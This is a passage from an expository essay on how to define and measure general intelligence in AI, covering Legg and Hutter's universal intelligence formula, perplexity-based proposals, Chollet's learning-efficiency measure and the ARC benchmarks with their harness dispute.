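Wolpert and Macready accepted in 1997 that nobody faces all possible problems with equal probability. But they warned that the existence of structure doesn't justify choosing a particular method, because the method has to suit the structure. For example, if the mushrooms' labels never came out all the same, the contrarian would be right in four of the six remaining cases and the copier in two. Goldblum and colleagues answer this well by identifying the structure as simplicity and showing that networks favour it. Their evidence comes from data that people chose to collect, though, probably in many cases because they expected to find a pattern.

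The reply makes it reasonable to call a system general without requiring it to do everything, but it doesn't determine how to weight the tasks. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on contract law and 0.5 on protein chemistry, and another has the opposite scores. Both subjects are highly structured, so we can't use structure alone to decide which system has the higher average. A law firm and a drug company would choose different weights, and neither would be wrong.

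Evaluators could use a rule to decide how much each task counts. Weighting tasks by what employers pay for them would give no weight to looking after one's own children, and weighting them by the hours people spend would make watching television one of the most important tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, so its weights don't depend on what people value.

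## A measure of intelligence that does not mention humans

Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ is unsuitable because it only compares someone with a group, and the average for a group of machines would change with every new product. *Universal Intelligence* therefore starts from their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives each part a mathematical form.

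### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever those actions affect. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent responds with an action, the environment sends a new observation and reward, and so on. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can.

Legg and Hutter conveyed the goal through rewards instead of words so that agents without language could take the test. Animal trainers use rewards for the same reason. A trainer cannot explain rolling over to a dog, but can give it a biscuit whenever it comes close to doing it.

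Their example is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and may switch to guessing none or two. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the dollar is the reward. With some imagination, a tester can fit almost any game, puzzle or exam into this pattern.

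The "wide range" consists of every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and the no free lunch theorems suggest that equal weights would be useless. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. In a number sequence question, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that look for simple patterns first will tend to score well.

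### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- **π** (pi) is the agent.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, and **E** is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
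- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the score.

Suppose there were only three environments and two agents, A and B.

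| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 | 0.016 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.016 × 0.1, or about 0.48. The same calculation gives B about 0.23. B does far better in two of the three environments, but A does better in the simplest one, which has most of the weight.

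*Universal Intelligence* uses this measure to compare several simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner, which records how much reward followed each action and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can't pick up even trivial patterns in other environments. An agent that remembers one more step does better still, for example when the reward comes from alternating between "up" and "down". An agent that also plans two steps ahead will climb a playground slide, even though climbing earns no reward, to get the reward of sliding down.

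AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, ranks highest on this measure. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights each one by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would come on this scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning programs might have more universal intelligence than people. The scale differs from grading machines by human percentiles because no machine's score depends on how well people do.

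The score can differ greatly from everyday judgements of intelligence. Describing a working hospital would take an enormous program, so an agent that ran one superbly would add almost nothing to its score. Complex environments can still affect the score collectively because there are so many of them, but nearly all of them would interest no one.

### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose a second language has a one-bit command for the third environment in the table and needs six bits for the first. The agents behave as before, but B now scores about 0.57 and A about 0.09.

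For most purposes, switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity too little to matter. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so the switch adds at most the length of the translator to every K. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a random string of a trillion digits. Legg and Hutter cited this result as a reason to trust K, but their formula puts K in an exponent, so five extra bits make a weight 32 times smaller. The environments with the most weight have the shortest programs, for which a few bits make the most difference.

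Hutter later worked out with Jan Leike how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score. One of their proofs goes roughly as follows:

1. Take AIXI, designed for one reference machine, and note its first action.
2. Define an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever.
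3. Choose a new set of weights that gives this environment 99.9% of the total and shares the remaining 0.1% among all the others. These weights still meet the mathematical requirements.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings it as close as one likes to the maximum score. They concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a choice of machine.

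No one has managed to define a natural machine, so it is hard to exclude perverse ones like Leike and Hutter's on the grounds that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to base the choice on how machines imitate one another, favouring those that others can imitate with short translators, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help much either, because someone then has to choose the standard machine.

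Another reply is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test, as Legg and Hutter suggested. A very capable agent could then adapt to whichever machine the tester picked. This would probably reduce the unfairness, but weaker agents would still find some machines easier than others.

The theorem moves nearly all the weight to one hand-picked case, as does Majumdar's proof that a verdict of AGI can depend on the weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary programming languages would produce wildly different rankings. The difference is that Legg and Hutter's formula was supposed to remove the need to choose the weights. Someone still has to choose the reference machine, which sets the weights, and people will choose one that seems natural to them.

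### Computability, reward and resources

There is no general method for calculating K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it did. Some programs never stop, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance.

Legg and Hutter answer that defining intelligence is different from testing for it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, but statisticians still test sequences usefully by looking for many particular regularities. This is a good reply, but it means that any real score will come from an approximation with its own faults.

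*Universal Intelligence* measures intelligence by the reward an agent collects, using reward as a signal that can stand for any goal. This may seem wrong, since someone can understand a great deal without trying to win anything. The paper accepts that an agent without goals might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argues that no one could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences.

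In a single environment, a less intelligent agent can still earn more reward than a more intelligent one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points to a series of ten-dollar notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and hands it over if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who gives it. A person not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The formula averages over environments, so this kind of luck should rarely decide a score.

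A more practical difficulty is that a test based on rewards doesn't separate the ability to work out what the task is from the ability to do it. Legg and Hutter mention this problem when discussing animals. It also affects language models, which can read instructions but can't use that ability in a test without them.

The objection about resources is harder to answer. The formula sets no limit on how long an agent thinks or how much memory it uses. An agent that needed a billion years for each move would score the same as one that made the same moves in a second. AIXI can't run on any computer. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's actions in a stored table, if the table covers a long enough initial period. Block's conversation machine works much the same way, so a high score is possible without what Block would call intelligence.

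A supporter can reply that the formula measures what an agent achieves, and that the resources it uses can be measured separately. This is consistent, but it excludes the ability to manage with limited resources, which McCarthy and Wang both consider central.

### Testing people and a simple learning program

In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test based on similar ideas for any person, animal or machine, of any speed or ability. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. It starts with very simple environments and short sessions, then adjusts the difficulty and time to suit the agent's performance. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with a measure that a computer can calculate and that also counts a program's running time. They also balanced the rewards so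 that random behaviour would score zero on average.

Insa Cabrera (2011) tried out a simplified version as part of the same project, in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*. One aim was to score humans and a machine on the same scale and see whether the gap between their scores matched the real difference one would expect. The machine ran Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every move.

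The environments in these experiments had only three, six or nine positions, connected at random. Reward and punishment moved between them along a fixed route that a player could learn. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that people did no better than Q-learning.

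This result may mean that the test was poor, since a program that can manage nothing outside such tiny worlds is surely less intelligent than a person. Or it may mean that people have no advantage at finding arbitrary patterns without any familiar context, as Legg and Hutter suspected in 2007. Legg and Veness lean towards the first explanation. They suspect that the test used simple random patterns that suit algorithms, and they point out that the original definition requires environments to come from a general-purpose programming language, which these did not.

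The choice between these readings shows that the circularity argument applies even to a measure that never mentions humans. The researchers expected people to win, and treated results that matched this expectation as a sign that the test worked. Changing the test until people win would fit it to humans, but keeping it would mean accepting that a small table of numbers is about as intelligent as a person, which hardly anyone would. Chollet objects to any attempt to measure intelligence without reference to humans. A less drastic conclusion is that nine positions are too few to reveal the abilities that distinguish people from Q-learning.

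### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness wanted to stay closer to the original formula. Their method replaces the infinite sum with an average over N randomly generated programs:

estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th program and V is the reward the agent collects in one run of the environment that the program describes. The weights have disappeared because random sampling supplies them. If a tester writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, every extra bit halves the chance of producing that particular program.

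This also avoids calculating complexity. In an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine, and added a ninth symbol that produces a random value. They discarded programs that never read the agent's actions or never produced output, and stopped any that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

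They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 turns the ranking, from worst to best, was:

1. an agent acting at random
2. a program that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores what it observes
3. basic Q-learning
4. a version of Q-learning that also gives credit to earlier actions
5. a version that adjusts its own learning rate as well
6. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI.

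Legg and Veness had expected this order. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter runs because it learned slowly, so the ranking depends partly on how long the agents run.

The result is some evidence that universal intelligence can guide a workable test. Most of the ranking also stayed the same after changes to the BF machine, such as giving it 2, 10 or 20 possible values instead of 5. But these were small changes to one machine, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold on a very different one. Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure, and say that others need to test more machines. They took some comfort from BF being the first machine they tried.

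A person would recognise little in these environments. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest did nothing interesting. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness. They considered using a machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that a challenge's weight would reflect how likely an agent was to meet it. Such a test would be more useful but harder to build, and someone would have to decide which features of the world to include.

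### Predicting text

The choice of reference machine causes less trouble for prediction than for action. Leike and Hutter point out that if an ideal predictor weights possible explanations by 2^(−K), changing the machine changes the predictor's number of mistakes by no more than a fixed amount. A predictor sees what comes next whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence gradually corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if it is convinced that opening a certain door leads to disaster, it will never open the door and find out whether that is true.

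In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using prediction to measure the most advanced AI models. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki wanted developers to compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

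Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about what comes next in a text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, and n the number of tokens. Then

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens that turn up, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it into a shorter file, because a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. K is the extreme case, the length of the shortest possible file.

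OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces the storage needed for each token from about 1.4 bits to 1.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This is an extrapolation, because the definition of perplexity doesn't determine which abilities appear at which score.

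Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

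| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 was far more capable because of its later training. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models hardly improved at pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone judging by perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

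Kaplan also objects that if perplexity became a limit, developers could change the number by altering the training recipe or the test format. He adds that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he calls possibly "a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Perplexity and accuracy can also rank models differently. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it is always right, and its perplexity is 1.96. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its perplexity is lower, at 1.11.

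Scores from different companies are not comparable either. OpenAI has used its own unpublished code as the test text since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic uses code of its own. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are generally harder to predict. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not the scores themselves. Much like the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, the choice of text determines which patterns count and how much.

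That text is human in a broad sense, because people wrote most of what language models learn from, and the code in the tests serves human purposes even where an AI model helped write it. Perplexity has no human baseline, but the choice of text to measure it on still depends on human interests. A raven can't take the test at all, and people do badly at it. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at guessing the next token of ordinary web text than even fairly small language models, which could do little else as well as a person.

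## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Perplexity gives two language models the same score if they predict text equally well, even if one was trained on most of the internet and the other on a single library. Legg and Hutter's formula also scores an agent by what it achieves, regardless of what it knew at the start. Chollet thinks these measures leave out the most important part. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills, at tasks that require more than repeating what worked during practice.

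Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, rather than by its skill, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Needing that much practice suggests low intelligence, even in a program that plays well. Within days of the program being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

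### The formula term by term

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. The learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of instructions for doing that task, which an evaluator then tests in new situations. Deep Blue, for example, was only a skill program in this sense.

In slightly simplified notation, the learner's intelligence is

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

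where the average covers every task in a chosen scope, and the sum covers every course of practice after which the learner reaches the required skill.

- **θ** (theta) is the level of skill that the task requires.
- **ω** (omega) is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
- **C** is a course of practice, and **p(C)** is its probability. Unsuccessful courses add nothing, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets half the credit.
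- **GD** is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test differs from the practice.
- **P** stands for priors, the relevant knowledge that the learner has before it starts.
- **E** stands for experience, the relevant information that it takes in along the way.

The last three terms all use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from x, so it measures how much of S is still missing for a learner that already has x. Then

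P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, Dₜ)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | B, L₀) / H(S)

L₀ is the learner before any practice, Lₜ is the learner at step t, Dₜ is the data it receives at that step, and B is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. If S is 1,000 bits long and the learner lacks 800 of them at the start, P is 0.2.

GD is zero if the simplest program that works on the training examples also works on the test. Chollet gives an example in which it doesn't. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Had the new point been false, the short rule would have been right, so the example shows only that the simplest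 rule that fits past data can fail on new data.

Now suppose that three learners all pass the same test. For simplicity, ω, θ and the probability of success are all 1.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Program with the solution built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience E | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty GD | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

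The slow learner has more experience because information counts whenever it is new to the learner, and a lesson it failed to absorb is still new when repeated. Chollet describes a fast learner that has what it needs after ten steps and a slow one that needs 90 more. Even if both go through all 100 steps, only the first ten count against the fast learner, while all 100 count against the slow one.

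Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's score on Chollet's formula, so knowing French history is not a disadvantage when learning chess. Relevant knowledge can lower the score in two ways, by raising P (prior knowledge) and by reducing GD (generalization difficulty). Someone who learns shogi after chess starts with a higher P but needs less E (experience), so P + E may hardly change while GD falls. They would seem less intelligent at shogi than if they had never played chess, although they learn it faster. Chollet avoids this by assuming that the learner starts every task with only its built-in knowledge, so the basic formula does not measure transfer between tasks. He says that others could extend it to lifelong learning.

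Nobody can calculate H, for the same reason nobody can calculate K. The choice of reference machine probably affects this measure less than Legg and Hutter's, because it uses ratios of program lengths, and a few hundred extra bits hardly change the ratio if the programs are long. The scope and the values ω, which Chollet calls subjective, matter more. Much as Carnap recommended, Chollet offers his definition as one that is useful for research, not as the one true definition.

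### Whether the frame of reference has to be human

The formula does not refer to humans. An evaluator could define the scope as problems that matter to ravens and calculate the intelligence of a raven, a person or a program within it. Chollet nevertheless argues that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary."

Chollet's argument starts from the no free lunch theorems, which imply that any measure of intelligence needs a limited scope. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups, and bodies that evolved on the savanna can climb Everest and play basketball, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple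 rule of always going to the farthest point next. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four. Since human intelligence is specialised and no scope is objectively better than another, Chollet concludes that researchers should use the tasks that matter to people, which are the only ones they can meaningfully assess "at this time".

This is a good argument for having a scope, but a weaker one for choosing the human scope. Biologists use a different scope when they test mice. Chollet also observes that people are poor at recognising intelligence in anything unlike themselves, such as an octopus changing its camouflage. But if this is a failure, then intelligence must be something that does not depend on resembling people.

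"Necessary" is therefore too strong, though limiting the scope to human tasks makes sense for anyone who wants machines to do what people do. In Chollet's formula, people affect only the choice of tasks, whereas a definition that required machines to learn as efficiently as people would also depend on how fast people learn.

### Wang's adaptation and Bennett's artificial scientist

Pei Wang's definition also puts efficiency at the centre without using people as the standard. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited memory and processing power, and new problems, which may not resemble earlier ones, can arrive at any time and need an answer before a deadline. A doctor in an emergency department works under these conditions. A program that sorts lists doesn't, because it always has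 all the knowledge it needs, and neither does AIXI, which needs unlimited computation.

Wang's definition therefore takes into account limits on how long a learner can think. Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, sets no such limit, although Chollet suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. The drawback of Wang's definition is that it provides no numerical measure. It explains what makes a system intelligent at all, but is less help in deciding which of two systems is more intelligent or how general a system has to be.

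In a 2025 overview of AGI research, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Scientists have to decide what to find out, design experiments and change their theories when the results surprise them, usually without enough data, money or time. Bennett thinks the main obstacles to AGI are now the number of examples systems need and the amount of energy they use.

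Bennett also disagrees with Legg and Hutter that a learner should prefer the shortest explanation, and instead favours the "weakest", the one that fits the evidence but otherwise rules out as little as possible. In Bennett's 2023 experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest explanation generalised correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. This fits Chollet's example of the points on a line, though binary arithmetic is a very small part of what anyone might want to learn.

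Neither definition depends on human performance. But anyone testing whether an artificial scientist was good enough would probably compare it with human scientists, so applying the definitions may still require a human standard.

### The ARC puzzles

Since no one can calculate priors and experience, Chollet designed a test meant to hold them roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the matching output. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every square correct. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

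Here is a much simplified example of a type of puzzle Chollet uses, where R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R . . . B | . . . R B |
| Second example | B . . R . | B R . . . |

The test grid is a column with red at the top and blue at the bottom. Most people would move the red square down until it touches the blue one, although neither example shows anything moving down. They see one object moving towards another and stopping when they touch.

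The puzzles assume only this sort of knowledge. Chollet took the list from a theory in developmental psychology known as core knowledge, which describes what people understand from birth or soon after:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact.
- Some things are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
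- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of cats, which people have to learn about. Psychologists have not settled the exact list of human priors, the knowledge people do not have to learn, but people seem to share most of it with other animals.

ARC limits what a solver can learn during the test, but not what it learned beforehand. Its score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill under restrictions rather than efficiency. This distinction became important once large models could solve the puzzles. According to Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024), the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

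In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but Willison (2025) quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that ordinary language models scored 0% and the best reasoning systems less than 10%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that the winner scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. Three other teams passed 85%, the mark for the grand prize, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

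All the winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they did not pass the puzzles to a large commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives some idea of how such systems work by describing another entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open language model each write small programs that turn inputs into outputs, test them on the examples, and pass them to another copy for revision. This is close to Chollet's picture of a learner that produces skill programs, but the language model starts with a great deal of knowledge.

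Systems that start with much less knowledge also do surprisingly well. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules using built-in detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, spending 30 seconds on each with an ordinary processor. By Chollet's definition, either system might be more intelligent than a language model that scores twice as high. Vakde, whose small network scored 44% on the original ARC for 67 cents, argues that nobody has yet exhausted ARC as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes language models and systems trained on many artificial puzzles.

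The foundation does report what each system costs to run, and on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* it describes cost as a key measure of efficiency. But this cost mostly reflects computation, which is not in Chollet's formula. A system may be cheap to run because someone else already paid to put knowledge into it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from late March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to learn by trial and error what the controls do, what is dangerous and what counts as winning. Developers can practise on 25 of the games, but ARC Prize keeps others hidden.

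To set a human standard, the foundation paid about 500 members of the public to play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system loses credit if it takes more actions than this. The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%.

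Counting actions is the closest any ARC test has come to measuring the E in Chollet's formula, because the count shows how much experience of the game a player needed. But it doesn't limit how much a player can think between moves or account for what the player already knew.

Models at first did very badly. In the spring none from the major companies reached 1%, and by December one had a perfect score.

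| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Using the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
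| December | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With OpenAI's memory features and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once such a model has understood a game, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had wrongly expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from machines, because it thought a model might eventually win a game but would need far more trial and error.

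Astra did this partly by inventing a shorthand. In a game with coloured mechanisms that slide in and out, for example, it wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze game, then added others for fighting and predicting the patrols.

### The dispute over the harness

The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do. OpenAI raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but could not play simple games. Its researchers examined the model's attempts and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past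 actions and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

OpenAI's researchers then used two settings that its products use. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is doubtful, because Opus 5's score seems to come from the hidden games. Those are evidently harder, since Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones with the same official harness.

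The foundation uses a standard harness so that every company's model faces the same conditions. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide which notes to keep, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to manage with that. This is reasonable, since taking good notes is itself an ability, and a model can do well under these conditions, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it scored 81.2%. The companies' own memory features also differ from one another, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's feature preserves.

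Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that models run with different settings are harder to compare, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

OpenAI has the better argument about how efficiently a model learns. Chollet's learner updates an internal state after every step, so a harness that deletes part of this state tests a different learner. The human testers kept their memories between moves. Millière and Rathkopf would call this auxiliary oversight, since the model failed for lack of memory and evaluators could mistake this for an inability to learn. Astra's results support this reading. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% however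 much reasoning it used. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and only 17.5% with a little reasoning, possibly because a model that reasons privately writes less of its reasoning in the notes that the harness keeps. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions.

Chollet's condition also distinguishes fair harnesses from unfair ones. A fair harness can include a general memory feature, which contains no information about the games, but built-in advice about mazes would supply priors. Tools are harder to judge because the people who set the baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The foundation therefore treats Astra's results with code as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

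### What a perfect score means

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had reached AGI, and it repeated this when Astra scored 99.9%. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, clear endings and no randomness, and ARC Prize does not think they represent the complexity of the real world.

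Within these games, Astra met the second half of the definition, at least in the number of actions it took, but it cost far more than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 per game even if it had covered all 135. The foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, and estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

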